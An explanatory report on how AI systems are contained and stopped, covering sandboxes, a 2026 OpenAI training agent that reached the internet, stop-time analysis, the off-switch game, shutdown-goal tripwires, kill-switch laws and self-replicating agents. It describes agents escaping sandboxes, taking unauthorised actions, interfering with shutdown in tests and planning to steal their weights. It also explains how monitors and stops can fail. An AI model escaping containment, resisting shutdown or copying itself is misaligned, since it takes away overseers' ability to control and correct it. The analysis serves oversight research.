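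Developers have sensible reasons to isolate models more strictly during development than after release. OpenAI points out that a model in development may not have finished its safety training, and that researchers deliberately test what it does with its safeguards lowered. A released model has been through more checks, and it often needs internet access to be useful. An agent sold to book trains, for example, has to reach the rail site. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly puts containment under the research stage, and protection against misuse and misalignment under public release.

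Still, a developer that never lets a model use the live internet during training will not see how it behaves there until staff begin to use it, and by then it also has access to company systems. OpenAI monitors all internal use that involves tools, so it may well notice a problem at that stage, but the model is already much less isolated.

Anthropic describes the risk from a connected agent as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It believes that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage keeps growing. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. If failures became ten times rarer but twenty times more damaging, the expected harm would double. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do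 too much damage for a general release, although it expects to release similarly capable models more widely as defences improve.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that personal agents recreate the conditions that caused trouble in the laboratory, where agents in separate sandboxes influenced one another through a shared service. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse belong to different people but share email, chat and documents, and they would be useless without them. A laboratory can close a harmful channel it discovers between its runs, but no single company controls all the channels between its customers' agents and everyone else's.

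### Whether isolation can keep pace

Virtual machines are the most common barrier, but security writer Bruce Schneier says of using one to contain an AI agent, "It won't work" (*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, 2026). He follows this with another author's conclusion that a standard virtual machine has too many features that a capable agent could attack. OpenAI likewise now accepts that isolated environments alone cannot contain its most capable models, and it does not describe its rebuilt environments as unbreakable.

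The optimistic view is that defenders will have the same models. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that safeguards improve as fast as the systems they contain. It has already had teams of its strongest models attack the new training environment. They found real flaws, and OpenAI sent out fixes. According to Constantin, they found no easy way out that the monitors would have missed, but OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws it does not yet know about.

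Much depends on whether existing models can adequately test a sandbox meant to hold a newer one, which may become more capable during training than any of them. The testing models have advantages that may make up for this, at least while each generation is only moderately better than the last. OpenAI tells them to attack, gives them a great deal of computing power and can repair whatever weaknesses they find, whereas a model in training is mostly working on other tasks and is monitored. A sudden jump in ability would remove much of the safety margin these advantages provide.

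Mathematical proof could in principle end the race for some parts of the system. In 2013 researchers in Australia published a computer-checked proof that seL4, a small operating-system core, keeps separate programs' data apart. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and it did not cover timing channels, which Lampson had described forty years earlier. Proofs can reduce how much of the system a developer has to watch, but they are unlikely to cover a whole training cluster soon.

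Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing a major training run, but treated the standards of aviation and nuclear power as a distant goal. In November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, would examine OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring on site.

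Isolation can probably last for some time for models in training, because one company owns the computers, can remove shared services and can stop work to repair a flaw. But the company has to keep paying for it, and a competitor that doesn't will be able to train faster. Isolation is less likely to last for released models, because customers pay for the connections it would remove. Developers can still limit what each connection allows, but they also need to be able to stop an agent that misuses one.

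## How a running AI system is stopped

Stopping a language model does not normally require its cooperation. Software runs the model in a loop, and once someone ends that loop, the model produces no more text. But stopping an agent does not undo the effects of its earlier actions, and the person who notices a problem may not be able to end the loop. The effectiveness of an off switch therefore depends on what it can stop and how quickly someone uses it.

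### Five meanings of "off"

People use "switching off an AI" for at least five different actions:

| Action | Who holds the control | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one task | The user or the agent's operator | That run of the agent | Orders already placed, programs the agent started elsewhere, and other runs of the same model |
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them, such as a bank or an email provider | Anything that needs the cancelled key | The agent itself, with any other keys it has |
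| Halt a training run | The developer | The practice tasks and the changes to the model's parameters | Saved copies of the model, and versions already released |
| Withdraw a model from service | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | New requests from all customers of that service | Copies that other people hold, and the effects of past requests |
| Cut power to a data centre | The data centre's operator | Every program in the building, including other customers' | The same model in other data centres, and the parameters on the disks |

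Suppose an agent that buys supplies for a small firm goes wrong. By the time anyone notices, it has placed forty orders, scheduled a weekly payment and started a program on a rented server. Ending the agent's task prevents further orders, but the payments and the program continue because neither depends on the model. Cancelling the agent's bank token stops the payments but not the program, which runs under a different account. The suppliers will still deliver the forty orders unless somebody contacts them. Similarly, kill functions on stock exchanges cannot undo completed trades.

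A cancelled credential may also keep working for a while. Many online services give a signed-in program a temporary pass, valid for perhaps an hour, and accept it without checking again with the issuer. If the agent has used its access to create another account or key, cancelling the original credential does not disable the new one.

Halting a training run loses little work. The software regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware fault does not ruin weeks of training. The developer can restart from the latest checkpoint, and can also run the partly trained model while training is halted. The halt mainly delays training and leaves chips idle.

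The fifth action is to cut the power, which is what Obama had in mind when he spoke of the power cord. Data centres have batteries and diesel generators to keep them running when the grid fails, so an operator would have to turn those off too. This would also stop other companies' programs in the same building. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) summarises experts' doubts from a Bloomberg article, including that a developer may not control all the data centres that run its model. If the AI is running machinery, something else also has to bring the equipment to a safe state.

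The broader actions disrupt more, so people presumably hesitate longer before taking them. Someone who would lose only an hour's work by ending a task will probably end it on suspicion, but few people would cut the power to a data centre without being sure something was wrong.

### Stop time on 20 September 2026

Stop time is the sum of detection, decision and execution time. Detection lasts from the start of the unwanted behaviour until a person or a program raises the alarm. Decision lasts until someone with authority decides to stop the system, or a rule written in advance triggers a stop. At Knight Capital, this phase took up most of the stop time. Execution lasts from then until the behaviour has ended.

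On 20 September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the internet, which its sandbox should have prevented. It was working on a research question and began putting queries to an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Stan gives the times from OpenAI's incident report, which lead to this timeline:

| Time since the first successful query | Event |
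|---|---|
| 0 | The agent reaches the chatbot |
| About 12 minutes | Monitoring raises an alert |
| About 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledges the alert |
| Not stated | The automatic stop fails to end the run |
| About 2 hours 42 minutes | Staff end the run by hand |

TechSpot counts the two and a half hours from the acknowledgement instead of the alert, which makes the total a few minutes longer.

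Detection took about 7% of the 162 minutes needed to stop the system. A member of staff acknowledged the alert within three minutes, even though it was a Sunday, so an empty office probably doesn't explain why stopping the system took about another 147 minutes. It is unclear how much of that time staff spent deciding to stop it and how much they spent carrying out the decision. They may have been investigating whether the alert was genuine, or they may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked. If they assumed it had worked, the automatic control made things worse than having none, because it gave them a reason not to use the manual one.

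Under a rule OpenAI had set itself a month earlier, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, those about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm was false. Otherwise they were expected to pause the activity. The rule is sensible because it settles in advance what staff should do when they are unsure. On 20 September the alert came well within the target. If it was one of the most serious, as seems likely, the manual stop came about two hours late.

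The agent seems to have done little damage by questioning a chatbot, but another agent might do much more in 162 minutes. In Booz Allen's laboratory test, agents got from a compromised device to an industrial control network in about a tenth of that time.

### What the 35-second limit covers

In November OpenAI announced a system that tracks the jobs using its models in research and can stop any of them. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds "of a decision to intervene". The Chinese report 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains the mechanism:

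1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped.
2. Whenever a job asks for more output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request, and the agent's loop has no next step.

The software temporarily stores recent permissions to save time, so an outdated permission can remain usable for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

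The limit applies only to execution. Had Control Room been in place on 20 September, its effect would have depended on when staff decided to stop the run. If they decided at the 15-minute mark and then struggled with the controls, Control Room would have ended the run within another 35 seconds. If they spent the whole 147 minutes deciding, it would have saved almost no time. The August rule allows up to an hour for alerting and deciding, and 35 seconds adds about 1% to that. OpenAI would save far more time by halving the 30 minutes its staff have to rule out a false alarm than by making execution instantaneous.

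OpenAI has also shortened the decision stage by making some decisions in advance. Its monitors can pause a job directly if the risk is serious enough, according to 凤凰网. A job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The automatic stop failed in September. If it works next time and detection again takes 12 minutes, a similar incident would last less than 13 minutes.

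Control Room "fails closed", meaning that if it breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers lose permission to use the models. A model therefore could not keep itself running by disabling Control Room. Failing closed does not help if the monitors miss the behaviour or fail to send the job's identity. It also allows a fault in one system to halt all of OpenAI's research on its most capable models, which a laboratory can accept but a hospital or power station that relied on a model could not. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for taking a model down.

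Even a perfect stop at this level ends only the model's output. Commands the agent has already sent still take effect, and programs it has started can keep running until someone closes the sandbox. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make seven more within the 35 seconds, and one call is enough to publish a password.

A faster off switch makes no difference if a run finishes before anyone notices what the agent did, and detection can take far longer than anything in the September timeline. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. In one case, an agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website for health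 statistics in June, and the authorities heard about it in September.

### The pause to 1 October

After ending the run, OpenAI also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use with tools. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the company's second pause in less than three months. OpenAI decided not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap in its network restrictions was closed and had run more tests in which people or models deliberately attack the system.

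OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, but did not resume training the model involved. It planned to start a new run with further work on alignment, so in this one case the shutdown was permanent.

A pause of this kind is easier than withdrawing a product. OpenAI's customers could still use its released models, so the company lost research time but not much revenue. The pause is good evidence that a leading developer will stop work just after an embarrassing failure, even if this delays its research. It is weaker evidence of what a developer would do if the signs of a problem were ambiguous and the model were already earning money.

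It is hard for outsiders to judge whether eleven days were enough. OpenAI both set the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. Kahn thought the incident suggested that the August improvements had been insufficient. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. The report does not prove that OpenAI restarted too soon, because such reviews are meant to find flaws and every large computer system has some.

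### The off-switch game

In some laboratory tests, models have interfered with the mechanism for shutting them down, even after researchers told them to allow the shutdown.

A machine would not need to fear death to resist being switched off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, by Conitzer, quotes a passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off first, so a sufficiently intelligent machine has a reason to disable the switch. The same applies to almost any other definite objective.

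*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, describes a machine that would not have this reason to resist being switched off. The machine's only aim is to do what is good for a particular human, but it is uncertain what that is. When it has an action in mind, it can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off.

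Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. An agent that proposes to tidy up a company's files might be in this position, since it will probably save time but might delete something important. If the human can always tell which case it is, the expected values are:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

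Waiting is best because the human blocks the action in the bad case, which saves 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Disabling the switch would be a mistake by the machine's own standards, because it would lose the benefit of the human's knowledge. Whatever the numbers, if the human is always right, waiting is never worse than the better of the other two choices, and it is better than both whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good.

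Real supervisors make mistakes. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever case it is. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and a bad one with probability e:

value of waiting = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

Waiting is worth more than the 4 the machine gets by acting without asking only if the supervisor's error rate, e, is below one third. Waiting is worth 6.8 if the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time, but only 3.2 if the supervisor is wrong 40% of the time, in which case the machine does better to act without asking.

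The result depends on the machine's confidence as well as the human's reliability. If the machine assigns probability p to the action being good, and p is high enough for acting to look better than switching off, then waiting is better only when e is below 2(1 − p) ÷ (2 − p). This threshold is one third at 80% confidence, as before, about 9.5% at 95%, and about 2% at 99%. At 100% it is zero, so the machine has no reason to wait for a human who ever makes mistakes. The calculation is the same whether or not the machine's confidence is justified.

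### Objections to the game

The most serious objection is that the game gives a machine least reason to respect an off switch when the machine is confidently wrong, which is when people most need the switch. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a machine may ignore a shutdown command if its programmers make a mistake in its initial beliefs about what people want, or in the way it learns from them. The game starts from a machine that already has the right aim and honest uncertainty about it, which is the difficult part to achieve. No developer can yet confirm that a language model has such an aim.

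Supervisors are a weakness too. Conitzer notes that any scheme of this type needs people who can judge well whether to shut the system down, and who act on that judgement. They may be unable to assess an advanced system or reluctant to give up its benefits. The assumption that people err equally in both directions is also optimistic. A supervisor who approves everything errs only by letting bad actions through, so waiting for that person's approval is worth exactly 4, the same as not asking. People who have just approved dozens of harmless requests are close to approving everything.

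Waiting also takes time, which the basic game ignores. With a supervisor who is wrong 10% of the time, waiting gains 2.8 over acting, so any delay that lowers the payoff by more than 2.8 cancels the advantage. The game therefore applies only to decisions slow enough for a person to join in, which excludes controlling plasma or shooting down a missile.

In 2025, the philosopher Sven Neth also questioned the argument's assumption that the machine values learning what people want and expects to learn it from their response. A machine might not value learning this, or might think that a person's decision to switch it off reveals little about what that person really wants.

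These objections concern what the machine's own calculations give it reason to do. People may reasonably want a machine that lets them switch it off even when it calculates that they are wrong, a stronger property that researchers call corrigibility. People would sometimes lose out by switching off a machine that was right, but these occasional losses seem acceptable until there is a good way to check a machine's probabilities. The game's lasting contribution is probably narrower than first hoped. It shows that a machine that pursues a goal need not resist shutdown, and that uncertainty about what people want is one thing that can remove its motive to resist.

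### An AI whose main goal is shutdown

In 2026, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, discussed a stranger approach, building on work by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others. An AI might resist shutdown because being shut down would stop it from achieving its goal, so developers could make shutdown its main goal. They would give it useful work as a second goal, to pursue when it cannot get itself shut down.

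One arrangement uses two sandboxes, one inside the other, with a simple button between them that shuts the system down. The developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, but keep the inner one weak enough that a system with any ability they would find worrying can escape it. A system without such abilities cannot reach the button and keeps working, while a dangerously capable one reaches the button and presses it.

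For example, the developers might set up a public web page and tell the system that a single visit to it will open the inner sandbox. If the system ever gained free access to the web, or could persuade a person to visit the page for it, the page would offer a quick way to reach its goal. A capable system may try to avoid most tripwires, but this one is meant to give the system a reason to trigger it.

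Conitzer gives an informal proof that the scheme works under four conditions, and presents it mainly to show how much has to go right:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a system between those two levels before trying anything stronger.
3. That system leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

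The first condition requires developers to foresee every dangerous ability, and the second fails if abilities improve suddenly. The third depends on training a system to have exactly the intended goal. A language model that has learned to finish every task might delay shutdown until it had completed the second objective. A system that did have shutdown as its goal might pursue it destructively, for example by disabling anyone who could turn it back on.

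The fourth condition may be the hardest, because it concerns people. If a company's valuable system switches itself off, the company can get it working again by making the button slightly harder to reach, and could do this repeatedly. Conitzer thinks restarting might be reasonable if the developers first study what happened and learn enough to be comfortable going on. OpenAI set conditions like this for ending its September pause, but competition would pressure any company to do the study quickly.

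The proposal is best seen as an addition to other safeguards, as Conitzer presents it. Developers can also use the tripwire without the unusual goal. OpenAI's automatic stop on internet access serves roughly the same purpose as the web page, and the company's monitors trigger it. That version requires no assumptions about the model's goals, but the monitors have to detect a model that may be trying to avoid them.

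### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act does not limit how long the stop may take. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and systems that screen job applicants. An organisation using a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk.

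These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. Providers of these models do not have to fit a stop button, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

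California's legislature passed a more direct rule, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. Before training a very large model, developers would have needed to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy of the model under their control, but not copies that others had downloaded. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut off a customer's computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

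A year later Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise serious concerns. The law drops the shutdown requirement for both developers and computing clusters. It counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers might therefore not have to report an episode like the one on 20 September.

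The incidents of 2026 revived the idea of a kill switch. On 18 September, two days before OpenAI's agent got online, Newsom ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works, according to Stan. Companies will have a legal duty only if legislation or regulations follow. In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the switch to the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September.

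The two federal bills differ mainly over the decision stage. A company's own staff will nearly always see an alert before a cabinet secretary does, so a government order could hardly have shortened the stop time on 20 September. An order would matter more if a company knew about a danger but wanted to keep the system running. Even then, someone at the company or its data centres would have to be able to carry it out.

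## What makes a shutdown incomplete or costly

Even if a control can end every run of a model within seconds, other people may hold copies that it does not reach, and so many people may rely on the system that nobody wants to use the control.

### Six properties that make a system hard to turn off

These problems belong to a longer list of properties, most of which people can give a system without the AI having any plan to survive:

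| Property | How it hinders a shutdown | How it can arise without intent by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The damage happens before anyone can react | Software runs faster than people, as at Knight Capital |
| Low visibility | Nobody knows that there is something to stop | Nobody reads the logs, or nobody understands the model well enough to see the danger |
| Redundancy | Stopping one part leaves the others running | Engineers add spare machines so that the service survives faults |
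| Dependence | Stopping the system harms people who rely on it | Customers build it into their work |
| Defence | Somebody or something resists the shutdown | Owners go to court and users protest |
| Replication | Copies keep running elsewhere | People download the model and share it |

An AI system that wanted to keep running could try to acquire any of these properties, and a high degree of just one might be enough. With present systems, however, people usually create these properties before the system tries to acquire them.

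Companies run a service in several data centres because customers want it to keep working if one fails. This redundancy mostly hinders outsiders who try to shut the service down, because the company that runs it normally has a control that reaches every site.

### How a service becomes costly to stop

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort 400 referral letters a day, work that four clerks used to do at 100 letters each. In the first month the clerks check every result, so turning the system off would cause almost no disruption. A year later, three of the clerks have moved to other jobs and the appointment software takes its input directly from the AI. If the hospital turns the AI off then, the remaining clerk falls behind by 300 letters a day. After five working days, 1,500 patients are waiting for someone to read their letters.

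The hospital's system became hard to stop without anyone deciding that it should. Each step saved money, partly by cutting the spare capacity that would have made a shutdown less disruptive.

Dependence on a system also raises the amount of evidence people need before they stop it, because stopping costs more. On average, stopping is worthwhile if the probability of serious trouble, multiplied by the harm that stopping would prevent, is greater than the cost of stopping. If stopping would prevent £10 million of harm and costs £10,000, it is worthwhile once the probability passes 0.1%. If it costs £1 million, the probability has to pass 10%. Staff will spend longer looking for the extra evidence, which lengthens the decision stage of stop time.

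Industrial plants have a similar problem finding people to take over from software. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 15% of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The figure concerns the loss of control systems in general, not AI in particular, and some of the other 85% could presumably run part of their plant by hand. It still suggests that most plants could not run normally for a week with their software switched off while someone investigated it.

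Some dependence on a service goes unnoticed until the service fails. In November 2026, an automatic dosing system put too much chlorine into a hotel pool at Phantasialand, a German theme park. The alarm system tried to send a warning by email, but Microsoft's email service was down, and 15 guests were hurt. *Microsoft's Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the incident, citing the German broadcaster WDR. The outage did not cause the overdose, and no AI was involved. But someone estimating the effects of switching off an email service would have been unlikely to consider swimming pools, and AI services that other software relies on will also have users that are easy to miss.

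The company that runs an AI system has a financial reason to leave it on. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It website that it is hard to get companies to turn off their sources of revenue. They say that when AI companies caught models planning to steal their own parameters, the companies explained each incident away, for example by blaming a contrived test. Some of these explanations may have been correct, since a contrived test can produce behaviour that ordinary use would not. But a company with money at stake would probably offer the same explanations even if they were wrong.

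### The return of GPT-4o

Users can become attached to a model as well as reliant on it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT, with no real notice to users. Many complained that the new model had disrupted the way they worked. Others complained that it was colder, and some wrote that they had lost a friend.

OpenAI relented within about a day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying customers would be able to choose GPT-4o again, and within days they could. He also admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o.

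GPT-4o contributed to its own reinstatement only by having been pleasant to talk to. Its users resisted the withdrawal, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen to those who paid. The episode is weaker evidence about shutting down a dangerous model, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o to simplify its product, not in response to an emergency, and lost little by bringing it back. A company that believed a model was about to cause serious harm might have kept it offline despite the same complaints.

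The revolt only postponed the withdrawal. In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it went ahead despite protests. The company said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day by then. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people, but far fewer than in August. The delay had made the shutdown less disruptive by giving people time to switch to other models, but that isn't possible when a shutdown is urgent.

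### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models with almost no notice. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a few partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior officials on 11 June.

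At 5:21 pm Eastern time the next day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick invoked export controls, which restrict transfers of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access by all foreign nationals, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

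A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that within hours Claude's landing page showed the model as unavailable.

The shutdown also cut off Americans, whom the government's order did not cover. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. European trading firms must be able to stop one program without stopping the rest, but Anthropic had no comparable way to cut off only the customers the order covered.

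The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Both accounts could be true if the company refused an informal request because it thought the evidence was weak.

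Anthropic's later tests support its view of the danger. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some of the models came from other companies, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests.

The government lifted the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It removed the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

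In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick made it a condition that Anthropic look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department kept the power to reimpose the controls.

The disruption the suspension caused is harder to measure. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might have Fable 5 inside sales platforms, programming tools and agents. Some software switches to the latest model automatically, so a company could have come to rely on Fable 5 without anyone there choosing it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals had been using it. Politicians in several European countries concluded that a foreign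 government could cut off services their countries needed.

When Fable 5 was suspended, customers had had only three days to build on it, and Anthropic's older models still worked. A company could often switch to Claude Opus 4.8 after some checks. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of how disruptive it would be to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses had used for a year, especially if its replacements had the same fault.

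The shutdown of Fable 5 is good evidence that a company can withdraw a hosted model quickly. Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", yet shut it down in an evening to comply with a government order. It did so against its own wishes and argued against the order afterwards. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that nobody had used export law in this way before, and that the government's power to dictate who uses an AI system is open to question.

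### Models that nobody can recall

Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced Amazon's findings. Moonshot has generally published its models' weights. A letter like Lutnick's would have had little effect on a model with published weights, even if Moonshot had been willing to obey it.

The parameters of a hosted model stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Customers send in text and get text back, so the developer can withdraw the model by refusing their requests. The parameters of an open-weight model are released as files, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot withdraw it this way.

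OpenAI can withdraw a model that it hosts, as it did when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, but it cannot withdraw one whose weights it has published. When it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days earlier, it acknowledged in the accompanying documentation that it would have no way to revoke access. The files take up about 60 gigabytes and can be downloaded in about 80 minutes at 100 megabits per second, and the model runs on a single data-centre chip. If OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in the model, it could publish a warning and a corrected version, but people could keep using the old one.

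Leaked model parameters are hard to get back. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the parameters publicly. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. A thief could also post the parameters of a model that its developer never meant to share, which is one reason AI companies guard them.

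Download sites can still remove an open-weight model, cloud companies can stop offering it, and governments can forbid businesses to use it. These measures would make the model less common and reach most ordinary users, who have neither the hardware nor the patience to run a large model themselves. They would do much less to stop a criminal who already has the files. The criminal can also retrain the model to ignore its safety training, and filters like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 work only if whoever runs the model keeps them on.

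Open-weight models also limit what a government gains by withdrawing a hosted one. Axios reported in June that Chinese developers were releasing open models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8. Removing Fable 5 kept people from using any abilities that only it had, but not from finding the flaws in Amazon's report. Withdrawing a hosted model restricts access to its abilities only until an equally capable open model appears.

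A hospital that runs its own copy of a model does not lose it because of a letter from the US government, a change in the supplier's product range or the supplier's bankruptcy. Europeans who want AI that nobody can switch off from abroad are seeking this protection, but the same property makes a dangerous model impossible to recall.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

A copied model still needs a computer, and somebody normally pays for it. Researchers have studied whether an AI system could pay for itself since at least 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, tested whether the model could make money and set up copies of itself, and found it ineffective. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as one that can keep itself running by obtaining and spending its own resources,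 without continuing human involvement. They argue that such agents are a near-term possibility, and describe four levels on the way to one. The people who could stop the agent change from level to level:

| Level | What the agent can do | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools through accounts that a person pays for | That person, by ending the program or revoking its credentials |
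| 2 | Hold money and earn at least as much as it spends | The company that hosts it or the one that supplies its model |
| 3 | Rent new computers and start copies of itself there | Hosts, if they remove copies faster than new ones appear, or a supplier that all the copies share |
| 4 | Change its own methods when companies block it | The same companies, with more difficulty |

Ordinary agents are at the first level. To reach the second, an agent must expect to earn enough to cover the cost of running the model, renting computers, using other paid services, making payments and repeating failed work. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run under some conditions, or about $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and costs would have about $32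 a week left for everything else, so it might just break even.

That calculation combines two different systems, and one good week doesn't show that an agent could stay profitable. The website that paid for the posts could also change its rules. Qu and colleagues accept that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have become far more capable since then, so the low score is now a poor guide to whether an agent could support itself. Measuring an agent's profit directly would be better, but Qu and colleagues note that the available tests rarely measure earnings and costs together.

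The third level depends on how fast the system copies itself and how fast hosts remove the copies. Suppose that, on average, each copy starts another every 10 days and survives for 20 days before a host removes it. The copying rate is then 0.1 per day and the removal rate is 0.05, so the expected number of copies grows by about 5% a day and doubles in two weeks. If hosts shorten the average life to 5 days, the removal rate rises to 0.2 and the copies die out. Hosts therefore don't have to find every copy at once, as long as they keep removing copies faster than new ones start.

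Even a lineage that grows on average can die out early. With the first pair of rates, and assuming that copies start and disappear independently, a single agent has a 50% chance of eventually leaving no surviving copies (0.05 ÷ 0.1). But removals may be far from independent. If every copy uses the same hosted model, the model's supplier can stop them all by closing a few accounts.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in tests, models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. That result is already old for this field. The fourth level, in which an agent earns money, copies itself and adapts to countermeasures all at once, is still hypothetical, though its parts exist separately.

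### Who could still cut them off

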